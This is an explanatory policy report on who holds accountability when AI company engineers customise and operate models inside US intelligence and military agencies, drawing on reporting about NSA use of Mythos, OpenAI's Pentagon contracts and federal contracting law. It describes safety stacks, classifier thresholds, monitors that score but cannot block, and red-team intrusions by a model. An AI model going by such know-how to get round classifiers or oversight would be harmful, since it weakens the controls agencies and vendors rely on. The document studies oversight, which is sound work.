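# Accountability when AI company staff operate models inside security agencies

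## How AI company staff came to work inside security agencies

Some American companies that make advanced AI models ("vendors") now place employees inside the military and intelligence bodies that use the models ("agencies"). The vendors call many of these embedded staff forward-deployed engineers. Much of their work is customisation, which means changing how a model behaves for one agency through further training, standing instructions, safeguard settings or connected tools.

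The best-known case became public in June 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had placed about six engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. According to the newspaper, the engineers were customising a model called Mythos and guiding NSA officials in using it for offensive cyber operations, which involve breaking into other states' networks.

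### The engineers at the NSA

Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* that Anthropic found an early version, Mythos Preview, could exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, it became the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Two people told Axios that the NSA also had the model by April, but Axios could not establish how the agency was using it (*Scoop*, 2026).

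According to *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026), one of the June reports, the NSA first ran Mythos on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and only then began to explore offensive use. The engineers showed officials how to work with the model and built custom applications for them.

All of this comes from people the Financial Times did not name. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the story, and Anthropic did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment. The largest gap is whether the engineers helped with active operations or only set up the model and advised on it. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* reports that the newspaper's sources did not know. The difference matters because an engineer who steers the model during an intrusion is taking part in an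 act of state, while one who only teaches an officer to run it leaves the decision to enter a foreign network with the officer.

The term "custom applications" is just as unclear. It could mean software built around an unchanged model or training that altered the model itself, and an inspector would need quite different records to check each.

No one has published the document under which the engineers work. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over limits on military use. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that one court upheld a designation in September, a month after another court struck down a parallel one. Paganini writes that the NSA arrangement exists because of an explicit exemption from the resulting ban, but gives no source. *Pentagon inks deals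 with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called Mythos "a separate national security moment". This suggests that officials treated the model separately from the dispute with Anthropic, but it does not identify any authority for the engineers' presence.

A person close to Anthropic defended the work to the Financial Times, arguing that a good defence requires a good attack and that adversaries will build such tools anyway. Paganini grants that the argument has some merit but objects that it leaves the arrangement without a public legal framework or confirmed congressional oversight. The argument is about whether the NSA should have the capability, so someone could accept it in full and still want to know who supervises the six engineers.

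A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), on the export order, reports that on 12 June the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company cut off Mythos for every customer to comply. A week later some NSA analysts learned that they would lose the newest version, Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) adds that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. On 27 June, Moon's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reported that the company was restoring access for selected organisations. It is not known whether the NSA was one of them or whether the engineers stayed through the interruption.

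That month, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The Economist's defence editor then posted a correction from an unnamed US official, who said Warner had misunderstood and the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's own networks to find weak points. Defense One reports that the official also said the red teams had since lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. If the official was right, a senior overseer had misunderstood what the model did, and some of the agency's testers depended on a vendor-run programme for their access.

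### The agreements with the armed forces

The military arrangements are better documented, because some of the contract text is public. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The office wanted people as well as software. MeriTalk quoted the office's aim of using the companies' "technology and talent" to develop agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own.

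A freedom-of-information lawsuit led to the release of more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, which The Intercept described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and warfighting, and to exchange knowledge with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give them test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on the department's AI strategy, brief officials on how their models performed, forecast the risks of future models, and run tabletop exercises (simulations of real situations) alongside military staff.

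These terms already went well beyond the sale of a product. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products. She was objecting to the forecasting work, but her objection applies at least as strongly to an on-site engineer who notices a fault in a model their employer sells.

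A contract amendment dated 27 February 2026, which accompanied OpenAI's move onto classified networks, added a provision for the company to embed engineers with the military to help government employees implement and use its system. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", an open-ended category that includes combatant commands (the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a type of mission) and the component organisations of the armed services and of a theatre of war. The government blacked out the whole of a section headed "System Oversight" before releasing the amendment, so the public cannot read the text most likely to deal with supervision. The same release contained drafts in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to keep refusals to a minimum. Both parties said the final contract did not include that wording.

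OpenAI also counts its staff among its protections against misuse. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes cleared engineers "helping the government" and cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". It also lists a deployment that runs only in the cloud and a safety stack that OpenAI controls. A safety stack is the refusals, monitoring and classifiers (smaller programs that flag forbidden requests or outputs) that a vendor places in and around its model.

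Under the contract clause, the engineers are there to help the military user, while OpenAI describes its personnel partly as a check on that user. These roles can conflict when a command that values an engineer for making the model useful asks for something the company prohibits. Neither the clause as The Intercept quotes it nor OpenAI's statement specifies whom the engineer should turn to in that case.

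OpenAI added on 2 March that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. Serving them would require a new agreement. The February clause therefore cannot explain or authorise an arrangement like the one at the NSA, even though the NSA is part of the same department.

There is less evidence about Google and xAI. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received about them, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, which may or may not provide for embedded staff and their supervision.

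### The companies on classified networks

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only one of the four companies' models used in the Pentagon's classified work. That changed as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic deepened. On 1 May the Pentagon announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that it had reached agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some early press reports count seven because they came out before Oracle was added. SpaceX is on the list because it owns xAI, which makes the Grok models.

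The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's two strictest grades for cloud computing. Level 6 is the standard for classified data, and level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight companies were already authorised to operate at those levels. An agreement therefore does not show that a company's model was running on a classified network in May, let alone that its staff were working on one.

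In September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By then, military users of Maven, a targeting and intelligence system that Palantir runs for the Pentagon, were working with ChatGPT and Grok.

| Company | Position on classified networks | Public evidence on its staff |
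|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First of the model makers to arrive; about 90% of the work had moved elsewhere by September 2026 | About six engineers at the NSA, on the word of unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | Contract amendment of February 2026; on the May list | Contract clause on embedded engineers, and the company's own statement |
| Google | On the May list | Briefings, seminars and joint exercises under the 2025 agreement; classified-network contract not released |
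| SpaceX (xAI) | On the May list; Grok in use in Maven | Briefings and joint exercises under the 2025 agreement; classified-network contract not released |
| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | On the May list | None found in the released contracts, which cover other companies |

Not all eight companies make the models that agencies use. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and Reflection had not yet publicly released a model when the Pentagon announced the agreements.

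### Why agencies want the staff

People who can adapt a frontier model are scarce, and the government has trouble hiring technologists of any kind. Nextgov (2026) reported in a May headline that Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme, had brought in 10 of the 1,000 technologists it set out to hire. A vendor already employs people who know how its model behaves and fails, including some things that no manual documents.

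The models also change faster than an agency can train its own specialists. "Every month this industry changes — maybe every week", Michael said in September, explaining why the Pentagon wanted several suppliers. Using several suppliers is meant to reduce dependence on one company, but it may increase the demand for embedded staff, because what an official learns about the quirks of one model only partly applies to the next.

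Closed networks also make it harder for vendors to support their models remotely. A vendor's engineers can normally monitor a commercial service from their own offices, see errors as they occur and send out a fix. On a classified network, they cannot see the prompts, outputs or surrounding data without a clearance and approved access, so either someone does the work from inside or the agency manages alone. Even on the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, access to a model has not guaranteed full use of it. One official told Vincent that a job that took 20 minutes with a commercial tool at home took four hours on government systems, where the official could neither build agents nor connect the model to an inbox. Forward-deployed engineers do this kind of work, connecting models to tools and data.

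The vendors also benefit. According to MeriTalk's report on the 2025 awards, the Pentagon expected the partnerships to improve the companies' understanding of national security needs. An engineer who spends a year in a command also learns what it will want to buy next.

A software supplier's help desk meets few of these needs. It answers questions from outside the agency, usually about a product that is the same for every customer, and the customer's own administrators decide whether to apply the advice. Embedded staff see the mission, may handle the agency's data, and can change the system themselves. If an intelligence analyst complained that a model kept declining to summarise intercepted messages about explosives, a help desk would log the complaint and perhaps suggest a different wording. An embedded engineer with the right access could rewrite the model's standing instructions that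 afternoon, and the model would behave differently for every analyst on the system the next morning. The change might be sensible, but an employee of a private company would have put into effect a decision about how an intelligence agency works.

### Accountability as four questions

Accountability can mean anything from good intentions to criminal liability. For embedded staff it is useful to break it into four questions that an official could put to any particular arrangement:

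1. Who may give the staff orders?
2. Who can see what they did?
3. Who must explain it, and to whom?
4. What consequence follows if the explanation is inadequate?

The case of the engineer who rewrote the instructions shows how the answers can point to different parties. Suppose the change also weakened a safeguard, and an analyst later relied on an output that the model should have withheld. An agency team leader may have requested the change, a manager at the company may have advised it, or the engineer may have made it on their own initiative. There may be a log of the change, but perhaps only the company can interpret it. If an investigator asks what happened, the agency may refer them to the company, and the company may reply that it did what the agency wanted. The consequence could be a reprimand, removal from the site, the loss of a contract or nothing at all.

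A government employee mostly answers to one institution, which directs the work, keeps the records and imposes discipline. Embedded company staff answer to two. The agency controls the building, the clearance and the mission, while the company controls pay, promotion and often the technical system. An arrangement can provide one part of accountability and lack another. For example, even a perfect log achieves little if nobody is required to read it, and severe contract penalties are of little use to an official who cannot find out what the engineer changed.

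The public record contains no answers to the four questions for the NSA engineers and partial answers for OpenAI's military staff. OpenAI has said that it runs the safety stack and could end the contract if the government broke its terms, so the company can observe the system and penalize the government for a breach. Much less is public about what happens when the company's engineer makes an error and the government needs an explanation.

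### The people who hold the answers

A contracting officer has the authority to sign, change and end a contract on the government's behalf. A programme manager or military commander may work with the engineers every day and still lack the authority to change what the company has agreed to do. The contracting officer usually relies on a contracting officer's representative, who monitors the company's performance but cannot change the contract.

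An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from within, with some independence from its leadership, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The Department of Defense and the NSA each have one. When AI company staff are embedded in an agency, its inspector general is the office best placed to compare what the contract allows with what the engineers did, provided that the records exist and the investigators can understand them.

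In Congress, the House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies, and the armed services committees oversee the Department of Defense. The NSA concerns both because it is an intelligence agency inside the department. Committee members can still lack information. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained to the defence secretary on 6 July 2026 that Congress had received no details of the eight May agreements beyond the permission for "lawful operational use". Warren (2026) requested the full contract language and asked ten questions, on subjects from autonomous weapons to the testing of rival models. None was directly about company employees working inside the military.

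An integrator is a company whose platform gives an agency access to another company's model. Palantir did this for Claude on classified networks, and its Maven system now gives military users access to ChatGPT and Grok. When an answer in Maven is wrong, the cause may be the model, the way Palantir connected it to military data, or a setting that an engineer from Palantir or the model's developer changed at a military command's request. An investigator may then have to question employees of both companies and the military.

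## Listing what the staff do and who decides each thing

Companies and agencies can truthfully describe almost anything embedded staff do as supporting the model, from answering an analyst's question to choosing the data that shapes every later answer. To hold anyone to account for this work, an official first has to break it into separate decisions and identify who proposes, approves, can see and can reverse each one.

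### What the job includes

The fullest public description of the work is a job advertisement, OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov*. It seeks engineers to "deeply embed" with government customers, including defence and intelligence bodies. The engineers work out what the customer needs, decide the order of the work, write the software and take charge of it from first prototype to stable production. Applicants need an active clearance for top secret and compartmented intelligence, or an equivalent. The pay is $145,800 to $280,000 a year, plus equity.

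Several of the duties involve judgement as well as engineering. The engineers trade off scope, speed and quality, advise customers on getting more value from their applications, and report what they learn to OpenAI's research and product teams. An engineer who trades some quality for speed in a tool that sorts intercepted messages accepts more sorting errors on the agency's behalf. The job advertisement does not specify who at the agency would have to agree. It covers work for many kinds of government customer, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI expects of its engineers than of what any one agency lets them do.

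Engineers who sit beside the users can also build faster than officials can review. During the war with Iran, US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo, put its own analysts and engineers, rather than vendor staff, on its operations floor. According to *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), they built about 33 applications in the first two weeks and aimed to have a first working version of each within 24 hours. One tool picked out and summarised the State Department cables likely to affect the command's work. Another summarised the past day's events for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours.

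At Transportation Command, someone who worked for the command decided which cables were likely to matter. If a vendor's engineer had built the tool, a company employee might have decided what a senior adviser read each morning, and few officials would have had time to notice with two or three new applications a day.

### Advising, configuring and operating

Embedded staff advise when they recommend an action and leave an official to carry it out. They configure when they change how the system will behave the next time someone uses it. They operate when they set the model to work on a particular task or steer it while it runs.

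Suppose an agency wants to find flaws in a make of router. An engineer is advising if they tell an officer that the model does better with a copy of the router's software, configuring if they build a tool that loads the software automatically, and operating if they run the model against a live router in another country.

One person may do all three in an hour, so a job title is not enough to establish which one they were doing. The system's records of which account changed a setting or launched a task are better evidence, but they don't include conversations. If an engineer dictates a command and an officer types it without understanding it, the records will show the officer operating the model, even though in substance the engineer was operating it.

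A vendor that only supplies a model does very little of this. Anthropic's role on the Pentagon's systems was limited to providing the model, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of the Pentagon's designations of the company as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a model already in use. The Pentagon's Emil Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or change the model in the middle of a military operation, but the court found nothing in the government's record to explain how it could do so.

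That finding relied on the company's lack of access, but an embedded engineer with an account inside the agency may have that access. Michael's worry had little basis when Anthropic only delivered a model, but an agency that lets vendor engineers configure one has to take it more seriously.

### Ten decisions to ask about

The decisions below are in roughly the order a team would face them. Where the public record does not show who makes a decision, the list gives the likely division of work, based on who has the knowledge and who controls access.

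1. Choosing training data. Further training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it imitates a set of examples, such as intercepted messages paired with good summaries. If most of the threatening messages in the set are in one dialect, the model may learn to treat the dialect itself as a threat. Vendor staff will probably propose the mix, because they know what the method needs, but only the agency can release its records. Officials can read the examples without being able to tell what the model will learn from them. Undoing a bad choice usually means returning to an earlier version and training again.

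2. Approving the customised model. Someone has to accept the new version for use, normally after testing it. The Pentagon's procedure for Claude kept the vendor out of this. The district court recorded that cloud providers and the department evaluated each model before approving it, using prompts that imitated real work and comparing the answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. That separation is harder to keep when an embedded team has built a version for one office and nobody else knows how to test it. Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* describes a wider trend of industry leaders gaining influence over the testing and oversight of products in which they have a financial stake.

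3. Writing standing instructions. The model receives this text before every user's request. An instruction to report a speaker's location only when two sources agree would alter every summary it writes. An analyst or an engineer can propose the wording, and an official can read it without technical training. Restoring the old text is easy if somebody kept a copy. Because an edit takes minutes, an engineer can also make one before anybody has approved it.

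4. Setting refusal and classifier thresholds. Training teaches a model to decline some requests. Classifiers work separately: they give a request or an answer a risk score, and the threshold is the score at which the system flags or blocks it. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 lets through more legitimate work and more misuse. Companies have settled differently who decides. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts OpenAI, which says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, with Google, which reportedly agreed to adjust its settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called Google's terms "shameful", as Fortune (2026) reported. In Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, a monitor scored prompts but could not block them, and Anthropic could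 not see the scores.

5. Granting tools and network access. A language model on its own only produces text. Tools let it search a database, run code or send commands to other machines, within the permissions of the account it uses. An engineer will often ask for the access because the application fails without it, and the agency's network security staff can see, approve and withdraw it. Withdrawal stops further actions, but it does not retrieve data that the model has already copied elsewhere.

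6. Choosing tasks or targets. Anthropic has listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude in security agencies. In each of these, someone picks the question, network or person. Officials will expect to keep that choice, and they can change it until the work begins. An engineer can still influence it by advising which of five foreign networks the model is most likely to break into. Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in operations, because its leaders had said the department would have to call the company for an exception to its usage limits. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the limits themselves.

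7. Starting a run. A run is one session of work on a task, and it may involve hundreds of steps without further instruction. Whoever starts it may also choose how long it lasts and which steps need a person's permission. The system can record the account that launched it, and an officer or an engineer may be able to stop it. Stopping a run does not undo an intrusion that another government has already noticed.

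8. Interpreting output. A model can present a guess as confidently as a fact. The analyst knows the subject and the engineer knows how the model tends to fail, so the analyst may ask whether to trust a surprising answer. If the engineer replies that it is usually right about such things, and the analyst files a report, the engineer has helped to decide what the agency believes. There may be no record of the exchange. The agency can withdraw the report later, though its readers may have acted on it by then.

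9. Reading logs. Logs can hold prompts, answers, tool use and changes to settings. Their readers can find mistakes, and they can also learn what the agency is interested in. The vendor may ask for access to trace a fault, and the agency has to decide how much to give. OpenAI says its deployment lets it "independently verify" that the military respects its red lines, which implies that the company sees at least some classifier results. An agency can close an engineer's access but cannot make the engineer forget what the logs contained.

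10. Updating, suspending or restoring the model. Who controls this depends largely on who runs the system. According to the district court, a deployed Claude model stays as it is until a newly trained one replaces it, and the Pentagon tests the replacement first. OpenAI, by contrast, runs and updates the classifiers in its cloud deployment itself. Anthropic was able to cut off Mythos for every customer in June. Going back to an old version also takes more than the old model, because the team needs the instructions and thresholds that went with it.

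### How a refusal setting becomes policy

The dispute over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon centered on the phrase "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the phrase comes from a version of the contract numbered P00003. Under that version, OpenAI would test, evaluate and refine "mission models" for "national security problem sets". It defined mission models as ones that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

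The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that P00003 was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the newsroom to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

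OpenAI said it had never agreed to the wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, called the document an earlier draft from the department and said the company had rejected the phrase. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. The two denials are consistent, and a clerical error in a large release of records is plausible. But neither denial explains why a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The 27 February version has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it, so outsiders cannot check what replaced the phrase.

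OpenAI says the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, whatever the final contract contains. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, so it depends on which requests someone tests. The same model might decline 1% of questions about moving fuel and 60% of questions about choosing people to strike. "Minimal" is therefore vague until somebody picks the test requests and decides which refusals to remove. The Intercept found nothing in the paperwork about the problem sets or the kinds of request involved. If embedded engineers did the refining, they would be turning "minimal" into a specific list of things the model will do for the armed forces.

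Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant little or no safeguards. She also objected to private companies making decisions about warfare that are states' responsibility. OpenAI has said separately that it is not giving the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off". A model that seldom refuses could still have classifiers around it, so the phrase alone does not prove Khlaaf's claim about safeguards.

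An agency can also have good reasons to want fewer refusals. A public health agency, for example, has to ask about dangerous diseases, and a model built for the general public may decline to answer. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to allow uses that suited the agency's mission, and the district court saw no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. A low refusal rate is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing. An inspector would learn more from a list of the kinds of refusal that the team removed, with the name of the official who agreed to each.

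### An invented team of six

The example in this table is invented. A signals-intelligence agency uses a customised model to summarise intercepts and look for weaknesses in foreign telephone networks. The vendor has embedded a team leader and five engineers, who handle training, testing, applications, safeguards and operations. The agency's mission manager runs the project, its network security officer controls access, and its analysts and duty officers use the model. The last column shows whether the official who signs each decision could explain to an inspector, without calling the vendor, what it changes and how it could go wrong.

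| Decision | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can see it | Who can reverse it | Does the signing official understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Training engineer | Mission manager | Both sides see the examples | Vendor, by retraining | No |
| Customised model | Testing engineer | Mission manager | Vendor sees full results; manager sees one page of scores | Vendor, by reloading the old version | No |
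| Standing instructions | Applications engineer | Senior analyst | Everyone on the project | Either side | Yes |
| Refusal and classifier thresholds | Safeguards engineer | Mission manager | Vendor | Vendor | No |
| Tools and network access | Applications engineer | Network security officer | Both sides | Agency | Yes |
| Tasks and targets | Analysts | Mission manager | Agency and operations engineer | Agency, until the run starts | Yes |
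| Starting a run | Duty officer or operations engineer | Nobody | Both sides | Either can stop it; neither can undo its effects | Nobody signs |
| Interpreting output | Analyst, with advice from the operations engineer | Senior analyst | Agency sees the report; the advice leaves no record | Agency, by withdrawing the report | Yes |
| Reading logs | Team leader | Nobody; access came with the account | Vendor | Agency, by closing the account | Nobody signs |
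| Updates, suspension and restoration | Team leader | Mission manager | Vendor knows what changed; agency knows the date | Vendor | No |

Of the ten decisions, the mission manager signs off on four that only the vendor understands: the training data, the customised model, the thresholds and the updates. Officials understand and sign off on another four. Nobody signs off on the other two, which are starting a run and reading the logs.

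If one of the four goes wrong, an investigator will find a government signature and may conclude that the agency was in control, even though the manager would have to ask the vendor what had changed. The testing engineer is a weak check on the training engineer because both work for the same team leader.

At a July hearing in the Anthropic case, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that there are limits to how the Defense Department can evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). This argument helped their case, which depended on the department being unable to detect tampering, and the court noted that the government had not explained why its own testing would miss it. Even so, the department can hardly describe models this way and also treat an official's signature as proof that the official understood the model.

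Vendor engineers do not fully understand the models either, and cannot predict every answer from a model's parameters. They do have experience of similar changes and tools to measure their effects, and an agency can acquire some of that without learning how the model works. Before signing off on a new threshold, the mission manager could ask to see and judge 50 real requests that the system would treat differently under it. This works less well for changes to training data, which can affect a model's behaviour on subjects nobody thought to test.

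The two unsigned decisions are a different problem, because the agency knows enough to make them but has not assigned them to anyone. If the operations engineer starts a run against a foreign telephone network during a night shift, a company employee has begun an intelligence operation without anyone's written authority. This can happen even if the contract describes the whole team as technical support and that description is accurate for most of the day.

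An inspector could fill in the same table for a real team by putting the questions to the officials and the engineers separately and comparing their answers with the permissions on each account. The mission manager may believe that only duty officers can start a run, while the access list shows that three engineers can. The table also goes out of date quickly, because a new permission can change which decisions an engineer makes without any change in job title or contract.

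## Deciding which tasks a contractor may perform

Once an official knows who makes each decision, the next step is to determine which decisions a company employee may lawfully make. American law reserves some work for government employees, however skilled the contractor. To decide whether a task is reserved, an official starts with a statutory definition, compares the task with published lists of examples, and applies two tests if the lists don't cover it. Even when the law allows a contractor to do the work, the agency may have to supervise it more closely or keep its own employees who could take it over.

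### The definition and the lists

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 (FAIR Act) defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, Congress wrote the act mainly to make agencies list the commercial work their own employees were doing. It defined governmental work to distinguish it from commercial work.

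Under the act, inherently governmental functions require either discretion in applying government authority or value judgements in making decisions for the government. They include:

- binding the United States to act or not to act, for example by contract, policy or order
- advancing American interests by military or diplomatic action, among other means
- significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private people
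- appointing, directing or controlling federal officers and employees
- exerting ultimate control over federal property and money.

Gathering information for officials, advising them, and doing routine internal work such as guarding a building or running a cafeteria do not normally count as using the government's authority. A company engineer who tells an officer which of two foreign networks the model could enter more easily is therefore giving advice, but one who orders the intrusion is using the government's authority.

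The ban on contracting out this work is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, not in the act itself. The FAR also lists examples. Schwabe's *Part 7*, a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, reproduces the ban and the list. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the White House office responsible for purchasing policy, gives a longer list in its guidance, *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011).

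Both lists include commanding military forces, determining agency policy, directing federal employees, and the "direction and control of intelligence and counter-intelligence operations". The policy letter also lists combat and some security work connected with it.

The intelligence entry is the most important one for an agency like the NSA, but neither list defines direction and control. The term surely covers choosing which foreign network to enter, but not repairing the software that an officer uses to enter it. For work between these two, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy advises agencies to classify individual tasks rather than whole jobs. In its purchasing example, only an official may award a contract, a contractor may draft the technical evaluation under closer supervision, and filing the papers needs no special treatment.

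The office reserves some work for officials because they are accountable. They answer ultimately to the President and must obey laws on the conduct of federal employees. The office warned that contractors may have motives besides the public interest and may not be subject to the controls agencies have over their own employees.

### Two tests for unlisted work

If a task is on neither list, the policy letter has two tests, and meeting either one makes the task inherently governmental.

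The nature test is whether the work involves the sovereign powers of the United States. The letter's examples are representing the country in an intergovernmental body, arresting someone and sentencing a convicted person to prison. None of the examples comes from cyber operations, but a state's intrusion into another state's network looks like the same kind of act, since a private company has no right to do it on its own behalf. The test is less useful for changing a classifier threshold, which software companies do every day for ordinary customers. The office conceded that the test's value might be limited.

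Under the discretion test, a contractor's choice is inherently governmental if it commits the government to one course of action when others were available. The exception is when existing policies, orders or other guidance both set a range of acceptable decisions and subject the contractor's choices to meaningful oversight and, where necessary, an official's final approval.

Contractors may normally decide which techniques to use, whom to consult and how often to test. They may also develop options or carry out a course of action that an official has chosen, as long as the official can override them.

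A contractor can still exceed its role without formally deciding anything. The letter prohibits involvement so extensive, or a work product so close to the agency's final version, that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. To prevent this, the agency must specify the contractor's decisions in the statement of work and keep enough trained employees to evaluate the results independently.

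The agency must also consider whether time pressure or operating conditions would keep officials from exercising control. The letter gives the example of security work in a volatile, high-risk place. If the responsible official cannot anticipate what will happen or specify acceptable conduct, government personnel may have to do the work. Much the same difficulty arises when a model takes hundreds of steps inside a foreign network while an engineer corrects it.

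The letter is policy guidance, and nobody can use it to sue the government. Courts are therefore unlikely to enforce it, but an inspector general or a congressional committee can use it as a standard for judging an arrangement. Its heading is addressed to civilian departments and agencies, although the text also covers duties of the Department of Defense.

### Closely associated and critical functions

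A closely associated function is work that a contractor may do, but that is close to work reserved for officials and could interfere with an official's own decision. The letter's examples include drafting policy documents, preparing strategy options, helping to evaluate another contractor and giving officials legal advice. Drafting a model's standing instructions is comparable, because an official who adopts the draft may be adopting a policy for every analyst who uses the model.

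Before giving such work to a contractor, an agency must give special consideration to using its own employees. The Department of Defense must also keep its reliance on contractors for this work as low as practicable. If the agency goes ahead, the letter has a checklist of duties:

1. Set ranges of acceptable decisions in the contract, and establish in advance how officials will review the contractor's choices.
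2. Assign enough qualified government employees to watch for work that spreads into official decisions.
3. Make sure that the supervision does not turn the arrangement into an unauthorised personal services contract, in which company staff work as if they were government employees.
4. Identify contractors and their work wherever Congress or the public might mistake them for the government's.
5. Avoid or reduce conflicts of interest.

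The last duty applies to embedded AI staff because an engineer who tells a mission manager that the model needs another round of customisation may work for the company that sells it.

A critical function is work the agency needs in order to keep control of its mission. Contractors may do much of it if the agency has sufficient internal capability. This generally means enough trained employees to understand what the agency needs, develop alternatives, manage the contractor and, if the contractor defaults, continue the work with the agency's own resources or another company's.

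The office declined to publish a list of critical functions because they differ between agencies and change over time. A model that summarises intercepts may be a convenience in its first month, when analysts can still do the job by hand. If the agency moves those analysts elsewhere, the same model may be critical a year later, with no change to the contract.

Closely associated and critical functions involve different dangers, so a task can belong to one category or both. An agency must supervise closely associated work so that contractors don't make officials' decisions, and it must keep capable employees for critical functions so that it can operate without the contractor. For example, an engineer might make no decisions for the agency but still be the only person who can restore its model overnight.

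If an agency finds a contractor doing inherently governmental work that the contract does not call for, it must promptly strengthen oversight or, if that is not enough, bring the work in-house on an accelerated schedule and, if possible, end that part of the contract or let it lapse. An agency that relies too much on contractors for a critical function should prepare a plan to hire or train people. For AI work, hiring or training could take a long time because the government has trouble hiring technologists.

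### The defence and intelligence rules

The Department of Defense can bar contractors from more work than the general rules do. Before the recent rewrite, *48 C.F.R. § 237.102*, part of the department's supplement to the FAR, barred contracts for both inherently governmental functions and functions "exempt from private sector performance". A task could therefore be off limits to a contractor even if it was not inherently governmental under either of the policy letter's tests.

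Instruction 1100.22 is the department's own guide to dividing work among military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. The relevant part for an engineer at a combatant command is its treatment of technical advice in direct support of combat. An official should take the exact conditions from the current text, because the phrase covers very different situations. An engineer who explains why a model ranked one vehicle above another is giving technical advice, but picking the vehicle goes beyond advice.

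The difficult case is when an engineer gives an explanation seconds before a strike, leaving the officer no time to consider anything else. This may count as advice under the contract, and the officer may formally make the decision. But if nobody in the room could have evaluated the explanation, the concern about time pressure in the policy letter fully applies.

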